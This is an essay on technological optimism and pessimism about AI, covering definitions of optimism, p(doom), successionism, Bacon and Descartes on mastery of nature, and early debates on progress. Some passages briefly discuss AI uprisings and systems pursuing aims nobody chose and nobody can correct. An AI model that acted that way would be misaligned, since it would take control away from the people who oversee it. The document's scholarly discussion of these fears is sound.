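# Technological optimism and pessimism about AI: mastery of nature, immortality through machines, and human obsolescence

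## What optimists and pessimists about technology claim

Technological optimism and pessimism are attitudes to technology as a whole rather than to particular inventions. Optimists hold that technology greatly improves life and can continue to do so. Pessimists hold that it does more harm than good on the whole, or that people cannot keep its harms in check. Both attitudes are far older than computers, and people have long applied them to imaginary thinking machines. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces such machines back to the golden handmaidens that the god Hephaestus makes to help him in Homer's *Iliad*. It also describes medieval rumours of scholars who built a bronze head that could answer any question. The rumours end badly, and in some of them people who mistrust the head destroy it.

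Artificial intelligence (AI) is the development of computer systems that can do what normally takes human intelligence. Now that companies are building such systems, old attitudes of optimism and pessimism about technology affect practical choices, such as how fast to build and whether to stop. These attitudes draw on several ideas: that knowledge gives mastery over nature, that progress happens by itself, that machines can defeat death, and that machines may or even should replace humanity. People who share one of these ideas often reject another, which the words "optimist" and "pessimist" tend to hide.

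### What an optimist has to show

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines techno-optimism as the stance that good does or will outweigh bad, and that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. He uses "stance" to mean something like a policy, a set of beliefs that a person maintains over time. Techno-pessimism is the opposite stance, that bad prevails and technology has a lot to do with it.

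Optimism and pessimism both come in degrees. A strong optimist thinks that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin and that technology is enough to bring this about. A weak optimist thinks only that the good might prevail by a small margin, with technology as one important cause among others. Danaher also separates pessimism from fatalism, the view that the future is fixed (though it may be a good one), and from cynicism, the view that human beings are essentially bad. A cynic can be an optimist, and Danaher notes that some prominent techno-optimists think humans are fatally flawed and expect technology to save them from themselves.

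To defend technological optimism, a person needs four premises. The facts premise describes how things are or will be. The values premise names the standards for judging those facts. The evaluation premise is that the good prevails by those standards, and the technology premise is that technology plays a key role in this. The psychologist Steven Pinker's case for optimism about the present fits this template well. He cites changes in life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and much else over some 250 to 300 years, and takes these as measures of how well people live. He concludes that the good is now well ahead, and he credits innovations in farming and medicine, and the Enlightenment reason and science behind them.

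Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death, make the same form of argument about the future. Their argument is more fragile because its factual premises are forecasts. A pessimist also needs all four premises, with the verdict reversed, so neither side can claim to be the default.

### Five objections and a modest version

Danaher considers five critiques of techno-optimism, some stronger than others. According to the values critique, optimists count the wrong things. More income and consumer choice are no great gain to someone who thinks a simple life is better, and radical life extension might bring boredom, or a society divided between people who can afford it and people who can't. Optimists usually reply by citing many measures of progress. If health, wealth, education and equality have all improved, a critic has to reject nearly all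 of these measures to deny that life has improved overall. This is a decent reply about the past, but it is weaker when one loss could outweigh all the gains, and many fears about AI concern such a loss.

According to the treadmill critique, people get used to each improvement and then want more, so they never end up satisfied. Danaher thinks this applies mostly to subjective happiness. Someone who lives to 150 has had more life than someone who dies at 70, even if they got used to the extra years.

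The unsustainability critique starts from the fact that resources are finite. Optimists answer that production needs less and less material. For example, an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics point out that total use can rise even as each can gets lighter, and that it has risen on most measures, including carbon emissions. In a cosmic version of the critique, the universe eventually runs down and every achievement is lost. Danaher has no firm answer to this, only the possibility that physics is incomplete. However, the cosmic version gives little guidance about this century.

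He largely concedes the insufficiency critique, which is that devices alone guarantee nothing. Somebody has to choose which ideas to turn into machines. Markets select for profitable ideas, democracies for popular ones, and scientific institutions for replicable ones, but none of them selects directly for what makes life go well. An optimist about technology therefore also has to be optimistic about institutions.

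Danaher takes the irrationality critique more seriously than the others and calls it in a sense unassailable. Nobody can foresee technology more than a few years ahead with any confidence. Michael Keary, whom Danaher cites, found that climate modellers often assume smooth technical growth, although past innovation came in irregular bursts, some of them due to luck. Confidence about the far future then starts to look like faith. The objection applies equally to confident pessimists, but that shows only that both sides know too little.

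Danaher ultimately defends a modest optimism based on human agency. He argues that it is reasonable to believe technology could help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Because believing they can succeed makes people more likely to act in ways that bring success, he thinks they should cultivate that belief and act on it. He supports the claim about belief with research from psychology, including studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who had positive beliefs about their own agency tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and looked after themselves.

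Mistaken hope usually does a patient little harm, whereas a society that is sure it can manage a dangerous technology may take risks it would otherwise refuse. Fear can also motivate people to act. Danaher does insist on action, which helps, but it also makes his optimism so mild that many people who are frightened of AI could accept it, since they also think the outcome depends on what people do.

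### Prevailing or merely improving

Another philosopher, Peter Königs, objects to Danaher's definition. Suppose a woman believes that technology will greatly reduce disease and poverty, but that the world contains so much suffering that the bad will still outweigh the good. Under Danaher's definition, she is not a techno-optimist. Königs thinks she clearly is one, because she expects technology to make the world much better. He argues that people ask about optimism because they want to know whether to press ahead with technology or restrain it, and that whether the good outweighs the bad overall hardly matters for that decision.

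Danaher anticipated this. Giving everyone in a wretched world one extra ice cream a week would improve it, he argues, but would not be grounds for optimism. If the improvement has to be substantial, we need to say how much is enough, and he thinks the only non-arbitrary answer is the point at which good begins to outweigh bad. This seems too strict, since many useful words have vague thresholds.

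Königs then adds risk, which matters more for AI. He asks whether we should prefer having the technology to not having it, given all the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Someone who gives AI an 80% chance of making life better and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity could be a moderate optimist in Danaher's sense, which requires only thinking it more probable than not that the good will prevail. Königs would call the same person a pessimist about AI, because a 20% chance of extinction outweighs an 80% chance of a better life. His definition better fits the practical question of whether we should want the technology. But it leaves open how small the chance of extinction would have to be for optimism to be justified, and people with identical forecasts can disagree about that.

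Some writers decline to judge technology as a whole. Oxford University Press's *A Critical Attitude to Technology* compares the general optimist or pessimist to a restaurant critic who reviews all the world's restaurants at once. A person who judges each technology separately can be enthusiastic about vaccines and solar panels and alarmed about AI without being inconsistent.

### Two questions under one label

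The public argument about AI uses cruder labels. "Doomers" warn of catastrophe, and "boosters" or "accelerationists" want to go faster. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, lists both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei as doomers. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, while Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems. Both expect AI to become very powerful, but they presumably disagree about whether to build it. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise describes a range of competing voices and ideologies where others see two sides.

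The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" conflate two questions, how powerful AI will become and whether that would be good. The first is largely about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argued that most people considered AI optimists do not believe in superintelligence. In his view, they expect another round of the technology business, with its usual fortunes and scandals, and feel positive about it.

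The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), take the questions in order. They first ask whether AI fizzles. In LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* entry, that means an effect on civilisation smaller than that of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution. If it does not fizzle, civilisation either continues in recognisable form or stops doing so, and each branch has a good and a bad version. The fizzle has only one version, since the less AI matters, the less there is to be optimistic or pessimistic about. Two levels of power are enough to place some real people:

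| | Mostly good | Mostly a source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **AI stays modest in power** | Kevin Kelly: steady, gradual improvement | Melanie Mitchell: job losses and disinformation are the risks that count |
| **AI becomes superintelligent** | Ray Kurzweil: radical gains in intelligence and length of life | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: human extinction |

Kelly, a historian of technology, compares AI to the car. The Week (2024) reported his point that 50 years brought no flying cars but did bring faster, safer and more efficient ones. Kurzweil is one of the transhumanists whom Danaher considers most hopeful about the future. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kaste (2025) reported his warning that time is running out to prevent the outcome in the title. The warning stems from the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system's aims and conduct match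 what people intend or value. Soares and others think that nobody knows how to do this for a system cleverer than its makers.

Mitchell, a computer scientist, is the sceptic of the four. In the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto in 2023, she questioned whether AI could pose an existential threat in the near term. Her place in the table reflects the risks she thought most important; she did not argue that AI is bad on balance. Her partner, Yann LeCun, spoke of AI's vast potential and regarded its dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. The forum post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* notes that the team was mixed. LeCun and Mitchell reached the same conclusion about extinction from different premises.

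Three years of rapid progress have made scepticism about the near term harder to defend, but people still disagree about how powerful AI will become. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) includes the disputes over whether AI will begin improving itself without human help in 2027 and whether AI is a bubble. The bubble question is not quite the same as the question of AI's power, though people often confuse them. A bubble is about prices, and investors can overpay for a technology that goes on to change everything. Sceptics are probably more numerous than the debate suggests, since people who expect little from AI have little reason to argue about it.

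Keeping the questions apart also helps with a number that people in this debate like to exchange. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. If we leave aside catastrophes from weaker systems, it is the product of two estimates:

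p(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence)

Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance and thinks it would be 90% likely to end in catastrophe puts the overall risk at 9%. Someone who is 90% sure of superintelligence but puts the danger at 10% gets the same figure. The first person has a sceptic's view of AI's power and Yudkowsky's view of its consequences, while the second is closer to Kurzweil. News that AI had just become much more capable would raise the first person's estimate of the risk far more than the second's.

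A few people would welcome AI replacing humanity. This position, known as successionism, has no settled place in the table. Successionists can share Yudkowsky's forecast that machines will far surpass us and humans will be gone. In Danaher's terms, they accept Yudkowsky's facts premise but change the values premise. Whether that makes them optimists depends on whose good is in question. Danaher allows optimism to extend to an individual, to humanity or to everything that exists, and he deliberately leaves room for views on which our descendants are no longer human. Successionists are extremely optimistic about the good of everything that exists but deeply pessimistic about the good of humanity. Königs's definition does not settle the matter either, because a 20% chance of extinction makes AI a bad bargain only for someone who counts extinction as a loss. Transhumanists can sound similar when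 they lament that humans age and die, but most of them want humans to be part of the future.

### How each hope carries its own fear

The same person can also feel both hope and fear about AI, because the two are linked. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each with a parallel fear. The hope for immortality, or at least a far longer life, comes with the fear of inhumanity, since a person might accept so many enhancements that they become more machine than human and lose who they were. The hope for ease, a life free of work, comes with the fear of obsolescence, when nobody needs human workers any more. The hope for gratification, where machines meet every desire, including the desire for company, comes with the fear of alienation, where people come to prefer the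 machines to one another. The hope for dominance, or power over others through AI such as smarter weapons, comes with the fear of an uprising, where the AI turns on its owners.

The same development can give rise to both a hope and the matching fear. In their earlier essay, Cave and Dihal explained the uprising by a conflict in people's desire for machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A machine guard clever enough to outwit every enemy may also be able to outwit its employer. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal argues more generally that the qualities machines would need to fulfil our hopes would also leave them free not to fulfil them.

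These hopes and fears are what people have imagined, mostly in the English-speaking West, and they cannot show which outcomes are likely. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people see the connection between them. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) found that Britons were more concerned than excited about AI as "the perfect friend", even though the description contained nothing bad. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Americans named jobs, creativity and social connection as things AI might both improve and damage.

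Whether a person feels hope or fear about AI is usually explained by how much control they think they have over it. This clearly explains hopes of dominance and fears of an uprising, which comes true when the machine stops obeying, but it explains alienation and obsolescence less well. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report on four expert workshops, identified perceived control as a core theme and described an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or its loss, recurred in films about AI. But a man who prefers his artificial companion to his friends may have complete control of it, and an employer who replaces her staff with software gets what she asked for. Alignment, if it means only that a machine does what its user wants, would therefore address the fear of an uprising but not the fears of alienation and obsolescence.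 It might even bring alienation and obsolescence about sooner, because people give more of their work to machines they can trust and spend more time with them.

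## How mastery of nature became a goal

Mastery of nature is the aim of using knowledge to bring natural processes, including ageing and disease, under human control. It became a deliberate programme in the early seventeenth century, when the English statesman Francis Bacon and the French philosopher René Descartes argued that science should improve human life as well as explain the world. Their argument reappears in much of the present case for AI, and part of the case against AI also depends on it.

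### Bacon's argument from causes to power

In *The New Organon* (1620), Bacon complained that centuries of Greek philosophy had produced hardly a single experiment that made human life easier. The crafts, meanwhile, kept improving. He concluded that philosophers had the wrong method, because they jumped to general principles and argued from those when they should have worked up slowly from observation.

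"Human knowledge and human power meet in one," Bacon wrote, because nobody can produce an effect without knowing its cause. He reasoned that people can only move bodies together or apart, and that nature does the rest. Anyone who wants a certain result therefore has to find out which arrangement of bodies produces it, and then set them up that way. This is what he meant by saying that people must obey nature to command it.

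Many of Bacon's contemporaries thought that human skill could help nature along but never transform it. In a later book, collected in *The Works of Francis Bacon*, he replied that artificial things differ from natural ones only in how they come about. A rainbow in the spray of a water jet is the same sort of thing as a rainbow in a cloud, and gold from the furnace is the same as gold from a riverbed. He saw no limit in principle to what people could do, except where they could not bring the right bodies together.

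Francis Bacon thought the human mind was too weak to find the causes of things unaided, and that progress depended more on better aids to thought than on cleverer people. He compared philosophers to men trying to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. When they fail, they send for more men, then for stronger men, then try athletic training, but never think of using a machine. Bacon believed the mind needed instruments as much as the hand did, and he wanted the work of understanding to proceed "as if by machinery". He meant a strict procedure for human investigators, so it would be a stretch to call him a prophet of AI.

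Bacon's slogan overstates the link between knowledge and power. Bacon himself cited the Roman writer Celsus, who said that doctors found remedies by trial first and looked for causes afterwards. Knowledge can also fail to bring power. Astronomers, for example, know what makes stars shine but cannot build one. A more defensible claim is that knowing causes makes success less dependent on luck. Bacon came close to this when he advised scientists to look for causes before useful results, arguing that one general discovery yields many inventions at once.

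In the preface to his *Great Instauration*, the larger project to which *The New Organon* belonged, Bacon asked his readers to seek knowledge "for the benefit and use of life" and to let charity govern it, rather than seek it for profit, fame, power or superiority to others. First Things' *Empire of science* quotes his view that extending humanity's power over the universe is nobler than extending one's country's power over other people. He expected "sound reason and true religion" to govern how people used their right over nature once they had recovered it. The essay objects that this optimism about power has no basis in the Bible. It has little basis in Bacon's argument either, since knowing causes doesn't make a person use them well.

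### Longer life was part of the plan

Both founders of the scientific programme included radically longer lives among its goals from the start. Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a story published after his death in 1626, describes an island with a research institute, Salomon's House, whose purpose is to learn the causes of things and extend human power as far as possible. A list of desirable inventions printed with the story begins with prolonging life, restoring youth to some degree and slowing ageing. Bacon also wrote a book on the causes of long and short life.

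Bacon saw no conflict between wanting a longer life and his Christian hope of heaven. *Relief of Man's Estate* (Daly, 2024), a study of the theological origins of modern medicine, quotes a passage in which he compares the body to a pilgrim's shoes and clothes. Christians hope for a promised land after death, he writes, but it is a mark of God's favour if "our frail bodies" wear out as little as possible on the way.

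Descartes set out a similar plan in part six of *A Discourse on Method* (1637). He wanted to replace the speculative philosophy of the schools with a practical one. People would understand fire, water, air and the stars as distinctly as they understand the crafts of their artisans, and could put them to use in the same way. This would make them "lords and possessors of nature", or "masters and possessors" in the better-known translation. In the original French, Descartes qualified the phrase slightly with *comme* ("as it were").

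In the same passage, Descartes welcomed labour-saving inventions but valued health more, as the first of all the goods of this life. He argued that the mind depends so closely on the body that if anything can make people wiser, it will probably come from medicine. He thought doctors knew almost nothing compared with what remained to be discovered. With enough knowledge of causes, he wrote, people could free themselves from countless diseases of body and mind, "and perhaps also even from the debility of age".

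In this passage, Descartes hoped only that people could "perhaps" escape the weakness of old age, and someone could stay vigorous and still die. An essay in UnHerd on technology and human obsolescence overstates this when it says he predicted that science might make people immortal. Later writers went further, including Condorcet, who in the 1790s expected the human lifespan to lengthen with no limit that anyone could specify.

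Descartes saw two obstacles, the shortness of life and the lack of experiments. He could not do all the experiments himself before he died, so he published his work to let each generation start where the last one stopped. He also wrote that hiding his physics would have been a grave sin against the law that obliges us to promote the general good as far as we can.

We can put the two men's reasoning together as one argument:

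1. People who know the cause of an effect, and can arrange that cause, can produce or prevent the effect.
2. Disease and the decline of old age have natural causes.
3. A better method, applied over generations, can find those causes.
4. People ought to relieve suffering when they can.
5. So people ought to pursue this knowledge, and share it.

The second premise has held up well, and medicine has done much to confirm the third for many diseases, but much less for ageing. The fourth premise makes delay look like a moral failing, and people who expect AI to cure diseases use it the same way. But the conclusion follows only if the search does not create dangers as great as the suffering it relieves. Neither Bacon nor Descartes had much reason to worry about that, because the worst weapon of their time was a cannon.

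### Did the goal come from religion?

In the first chapter of Genesis, God tells human beings to fill the earth, subdue it and have dominion over the animals. In *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis*, the historian Lynn White (1967) argued that this idea lies behind both modern technology and the damage it does. He pointed out that the West's lead in technology is much older than modern science. Europeans were using water power in industry by the year 1000, wind power by the late twelfth century and mechanical clocks by the early fourteenth. He therefore looked for the cause of this lead in medieval assumptions.

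White's most vivid example is the heavy plough, which some peasants in northern Europe were using by the late seventh century. It turned the soil over and needed about eight oxen instead of two. No family owned eight oxen, so peasants pooled them and began to receive land according to what they contributed rather than what their families needed. White thought this was when farmers stopped being part of nature and became its exploiters. Illustrated calendars had shown the months as passive figures, but shortly before 830 they began to show men ploughing, felling trees and butchering pigs.

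White thought these changes fitted the religion of the people who made them. Christianity taught that God had made the physical world to serve human purposes. It also drove out the older belief that every spring, tree and hill had a guardian spirit, so people could mine a hill without worrying about offending its spirit.

The Greek-speaking East was just as Christian and read the same Genesis, yet White found no marked technical innovation there after the late seventh century. He explained that Greek Christians understood sin as ignorance and sought illumination, while Latin Christians understood it as wrongdoing and sought right action. He may be right, but then the doctrine of dominion was not enough to produce the technology. The plough is also ambiguous evidence, because a new tool could have changed how peasants thought about the land without any influence from theology.

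David Noble, another historian, argued more broadly in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineering had long been a religious project to recover the likeness to God that Adam lost when he was expelled from Eden. Noble traced the idea from the ninth-century philosopher Erigena, who gave the practical arts a place in salvation, through monks and Freemasons to the builders of spacecraft and AI. He thought the project was harmful because people who seek transcendence tend to neglect ordinary human needs.

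Bacon is the strongest evidence for Noble's view. In a passage that Daly quotes, he says that the Fall cost humanity its innocence and dominion over creation, and that people can partly repair the first loss through religion and the second through "arts and sciences". An essay in the journal The New Atlantis concludes that his programme was never secular, and that he wanted religious reform to restore humanity's relation to God and science to restore its dominion over nature. Some earlier scholars thought Bacon's piety was for show, but much of his argument depends on it.

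The evidence is weaker for most other inventors. Noble showed that many of them used religious language, but not that they would have built different things without it. People also build ships, mills and computers to make money and win wars.

Peter Harrison, a historian of science and religion, disputed White's timing. In a 1999 article on Genesis and early modern science, he argued that early Christian and medieval readers often took "dominion" as a moral lesson, in which the beasts stood for a person's own passions and ruling them meant self-control. Writers began to use the verse regularly to justify investigating and managing the physical world only in the seventeenth century, when literal readings of the Bible had gained ground. Credo Magazine's *Retrieving an Ancient Sacramental Ecology, Part 3* likewise finds that Renaissance thinkers gave "dominion" a new meaning. Harrison added that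 many of the seventeenth-century writers hoped to repair an earth damaged by the Fall and did not see themselves as plundering it. His account keeps a religious source for the goal of mastery but undermines White's case for a medieval origin.

Social historians raised a different objection. Attfield, in *Social History, Religion, and Technology*, endorsed Elspeth Whitney's criticism that White relied on a single cause. She argued that White and some of his theological opponents focused on individual beliefs and neglected economic life and institutions. Attfield accepted much of this but thought a full explanation still had to include beliefs. White's own dating supports the social historians. He wrote that Bacon's creed, that scientific knowledge means power over nature, was not widely practiced until about 1850, except in the chemical industries. The delay of more than two centuries suggests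 that putting the creed into practice depended on laboratories and factories as well as scripture.

So religion probably helped to make mastery respectable and gave Bacon his reasons for pursuing it. This does not count against the goal, because a secular doctor can accept all five steps of the argument above without believing in Adam. But she loses Bacon's assurance that true religion will keep the new power in good hands, and she needs another assurance to replace it.

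### Power over nature and power over people

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people hold over others, with nature as their instrument. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. Their owners can sell or withhold them. Aeroplanes can also be used to bomb people and radio to spread propaganda, and contraception gives the living power over who will exist later.

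Lewis then imagined a generation that could shape its descendants' minds and bodies at will. The descendants would not be powerful, since they would be whatever their makers chose. The makers, having decided that values are something to manufacture, would have only their own impulses to guide them. Because those impulses are products of nature, Lewis argued, the attempt to master nature would end with nature controlling humans.

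Power over nature often doesn't give some people power over others. A vaccine gives people power over a virus, and a child who has had it is not in anyone's power. Lewis can answer that somebody still decides who gets the vaccine, but that is an argument for fair distribution, and he needed to show more than that. *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, a defence of Bacon against several critics, goes further and accuses Lewis of telling people to submit to reality, even to poverty or plague. The accusation is unfair, because Lewis said he was not attacking science, and his real target was the remaking of human beings.

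Lewis's argument is strongest when few people hold the power and the rest cannot undo what they do with it. In Bacon's own fiction, for example, the members of Salomon's House decide among themselves which inventions to publish, swear an oath of secrecy and keep some discoveries even from the state. Bacon presents them as wise and kind, but readers who share Lewis's worry will ask what less wise or kind people would do with the same power.

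Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in American exile during the Second World War, thought that mastering nature also harms the people who do it. They opened the book with Bacon. They argued that to control nature, people learn to see things as interchangeable material and ask only what they can do with it. In their view, managers come to see workers the same way, and individuals learn to suppress their own feelings for the sake of efficiency.

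They illustrated this with Homer's Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without dying of it. He blocks his sailors' ears with wax so that they keep rowing, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song but not act on it. The ship gets past the danger, but this requires obedience from the crew and self-denial from Odysseus.

Carolyn Merchant's *The Death of Nature* (1980) offers some historical support for the idea that dominating nature leads people to dominate each other. Merchant describes how the old image of the earth as a nurturing mother restrained people from digging for gold, and how the language of dominion spread from religion into social and political life as the economy modernised. Yet ancient slave-owners and medieval lords ruled over other people long before modern science, with little technical control over nature, while some of the most technically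 advanced societies abolished slavery and gave everyone the vote. Domination of nature may encourage domination of people, but the history does not show that it has to.

Jürgen Habermas, once Adorno's assistant, objected that if reason is only a tool of domination, Horkheimer and Adorno could not trust the reasoning behind their own critique. He thought they had overlooked the kind of reasoning people use to reach agreement, which treats the other person as someone to convince. Horkheimer and Adorno had partly seen the problem, since they also held that a free society is impossible without enlightened thought. Their argument works better as a warning about the habit of using reason to dominate than as a theory of all reason.

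### When the instrument can act

All these writers, including Bacon's critics, assumed that the instruments of mastery have no aims. For Bacon, instruments of the mind supply suggestions or warnings, and a person decides what to do. But an AI agent can choose and carry out the steps towards a goal, so anyone who relies on it depends on its aims as well as on how well it works.

AI also weakens the link Bacon drew between knowledge and power. Developers train AI systems without understanding in detail how the systems reach their answers, which is why UnHerd calls the technology a black box. Developers can produce the effect without knowing the cause, much like the doctors in Celsus's story. If an AI system finds a cure that no scientist can understand, people will have the benefit Bacon wanted without the knowledge he thought would give them command of nature.

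AI makes Lewis's argument more pressing in the near term, because a few companies own the most capable systems and choose the aims they train into them. But Lewis assumed that some human always ends up with the power. If a system pursues aims that nobody chose, and nobody can correct it, then no human holds the power, and sharing the technology more fairly would not solve the problem.

The UnHerd essay argues that Descartes's ideas lead directly to machines that make people obsolete. It connects the two mainly through the Irish scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 named the natural world, the human body and human psychology as the three enemies of the rational soul. Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and imagined his descendants as brains in vats, with ordinary people perhaps living on in a kind of zoo without knowing it. The essay treats this future as technology's natural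 conclusion. However, Descartes wanted medicine to make human beings healthier and wiser. Moving from his goal to Bernal's requires a change of values, from helping human beings to improving on them, and no discovery about causes forces anyone to make that change.

Others appeal to the old goal of mastery as a reason to restrain AI. In November 2026 the news site Axios asked Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, why so many people hate AI. The interview took place during a dispute reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing the first chapter of Genesis, Moore said God gave humanity dominion over land, air and sea, and "that dominion was given to humanity, not to robots" (Curi, 2026, *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us*). He concluded, "So I think it's about losing control" (The Christian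 Post, 2026, *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'*).

White blamed this verse for people's readiness to exploit nature with technology, and Moore used it to set a limit on technology. The two uses are compatible because both take Genesis to put humans in charge. Someone who holds this ideal of mastery has reason to be optimistic about tools that extend human control, such as medicine, and pessimistic about machines that might take it over, such as a superintelligence.

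Moore's remark about why people dislike AI is a politician's impression, not a survey result. Curi reports that he called the issue "man versus machine" but also attacked billionaires and the influence of a small group of companies. That second criticism is closer to Lewis's complaint. Laws against concentrated power might deal with the companies without addressing the problem of control.

Moore is not against using AI. According to The Christian Post, Maryland used it in 2024 to enrol children automatically in a summer food programme that fed more than 605,000 of them, and he wants "human-led" guardrails. A ruler who delegates to a minister is still in charge as long as she can judge his work well enough to know when to dismiss him, and has the power to do so. Maryland's officials can presumably check who received the food benefit and go back to paper forms if the software fails. A system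 that ran much of the economy, by methods its users could not follow, would be far harder to remove.

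## Why progress came to seem automatic

Bacon and Descartes thought people could greatly improve human life if they found the right method and worked at it for generations. Neither thought this would happen by itself. By the 1790s, some writers were arguing that improvement was bound to continue, and many people now assume the same about AI. The belief in automatic progress combines two claims, that technical advance continues by itself and that it improves people's lives. A person can accept one without the other, for example by being sure that machines will keep getting better but doubting that people's lives will.

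### The quarrel of the 1790s

The French mathematician Condorcet wrote *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* while hiding from the revolutionary government. It is the last chapter of his history of the human mind, which came out after he died in prison in 1794. In it, he reasoned that science depends on the laws of nature being constant, and that if those laws let people predict natural events, a philosopher should be able to predict humanity's future from its past.

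Condorcet then considered the worry that progress might stop once there was too much for a mind to learn. He replied that as facts multiply, people group them under general laws and find simpler proofs, so what once took a genius becomes a school lesson. A young man leaving school in his day, he wrote, might know more mathematics than Newton had. Better teaching would produce more scientists, who would improve teaching in turn. Knowledge could therefore keep growing even if human brains stayed the same.

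This is still one of the better reasons to expect science to continue. Condorcet's argument that knowledge makes people good is much weaker. He thought nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue in an unbreakable chain. In his view, people do wrong mainly because they mistake their own interests or live under bad laws, and knowledge would correct both. But Germany had some of the best universities in the world when the Nazis took power, and that learning didn't prevent it.

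Condorcet also expected longer lives. Better food, housing and medicine would end contagious disease, and eventually people would die only from accidents or slow decay. "Certainly man will not become immortal," he wrote, but the time between birth and natural death might keep lengthening. He called this increase "indefinite" and gave the word two meanings. The average lifespan might approach a limit without ever reaching it, rising from 99 years to 99.9, then 99.99. Or it might eventually exceed any given number. He admitted that nobody knew which was true.

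Condorcet was more careful here than his reputation suggests. In *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, a translation of the same chapter, Baker (2004) notes that "perfectibility" sounds more absolute in modern English than it did in eighteenth-century French, and often prefers "betterment". But Condorcet was not careful about reversals. In his introduction, excerpted in *Progress of the Human Mind*, he wrote that progress would vary in speed but "will never be reversed" unless something happened to the planet. Progress could still collapse even if it has no known limit.

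The English philosopher William Godwin, in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), went further and suggested that people might one day be immortal. He was answering the objection that a society with equal property would become overpopulated. He argued that the mind already affects the body, since a shock makes the heart race and good news can speed a recovery. In time people might learn to control the processes that make them age, though they would have to abolish sleep first. They would also lose interest in sex and stop having children, so the earth would not fill up.

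Godwin wrote that if we have a little power now and the mind is "essentially progressive", then that power "may, and, barring any extraordinary concussions of nature, infallibly will" grow beyond any bounds. He moves from possibility to certainty in one sentence, and his only support is the word "progressive", which already assumes that the mind will keep advancing. But he called the idea a probable conjecture and said his political case did not depend on it. In the later text of *Political Justice*, the idea appears in an appendix on health.

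The economist Thomas Malthus replied to both men in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs, and believed they could refine the breed as much as they liked. If that were true, Malthus pointed out, the heads and legs would eventually shrink to nothing. Nobody could say how small they would get, but he was sure they would never be as small as a rat's. Likewise, nobody has seen the finest carnation that could ever grow, but no gardener will produce one the size of a large cabbage. Malthus therefore distinguished unlimited progress from progress "where the limit is merely undefined".

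Malthus argued against Godwin that a small effect does not show that a large one is possible. A man with a strong enough motive may walk twenty miles without noticing that he is tired, but if we keep doubling the motive and sending him another twenty miles, his muscles will soon limit how far he can go. Malthus expected great discoveries in science, but he thought that a forecast without some sign in past experience was no better than predicting that people will grow eyes in the backs of their heads.

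Malthus was right about the logic, but his point also limits pessimists, who can't say that progress will soon reach a limit if nobody knows where that limit is. His main example was the length of human life, which he saw no sign of increasing. Average life expectancy worldwide has since risen from about 30 years to about 73, but much of the rise came from saving children, which is little evidence that the natural span has changed. The longest documented life lasted 122 years and ended in 1997, and nobody has matched it since. So we still don't know which of Condorcet's two meanings is right.

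Another of his examples was the telescope. Early makers, he wrote, probably thought that bigger instruments would always be better, until they found that large ones gathered too little light, showed too little of the sky and magnified the disturbances of the air. He thought experience had revealed a limit, but it was a limit on the telescopes of 1798. Astronomers later built better mirrors, replaced the eye with cameras and put telescopes in space, where no air disturbs the image.

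### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal

A century later, the American historian Henry Adams tried to support the case for continuing progress with numbers. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he measured progress by the power people could use. World coal output had doubled roughly every ten years from 1840 to 1900, and by 1900 each ton yielded three or four times as much power as in 1840. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower ship. Halving that figure for each earlier decade gives 234 horsepower in 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

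Adams had no coal figures for the years before about 1820, so he carried his ratio back to 1400 largely by assumption, writing that "theory may assume what it likes". He also carried it forward, and concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. If his ten-year doubling had held, the world would have mined about 800 billion tonnes of coal in 2000, but it mined about five billion. Coal was only his measure, and people had also turned to oil, gas and nuclear power, but energy use from all sources rose only about tenfold over the century, not the thousandfold his rule implied.

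Adams made a bolder forecast in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay finished in January 1909 and collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The Religious Phase had lasted about 90,000 years and the Mechanical Phase 300, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would then last about 17.5 years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025.

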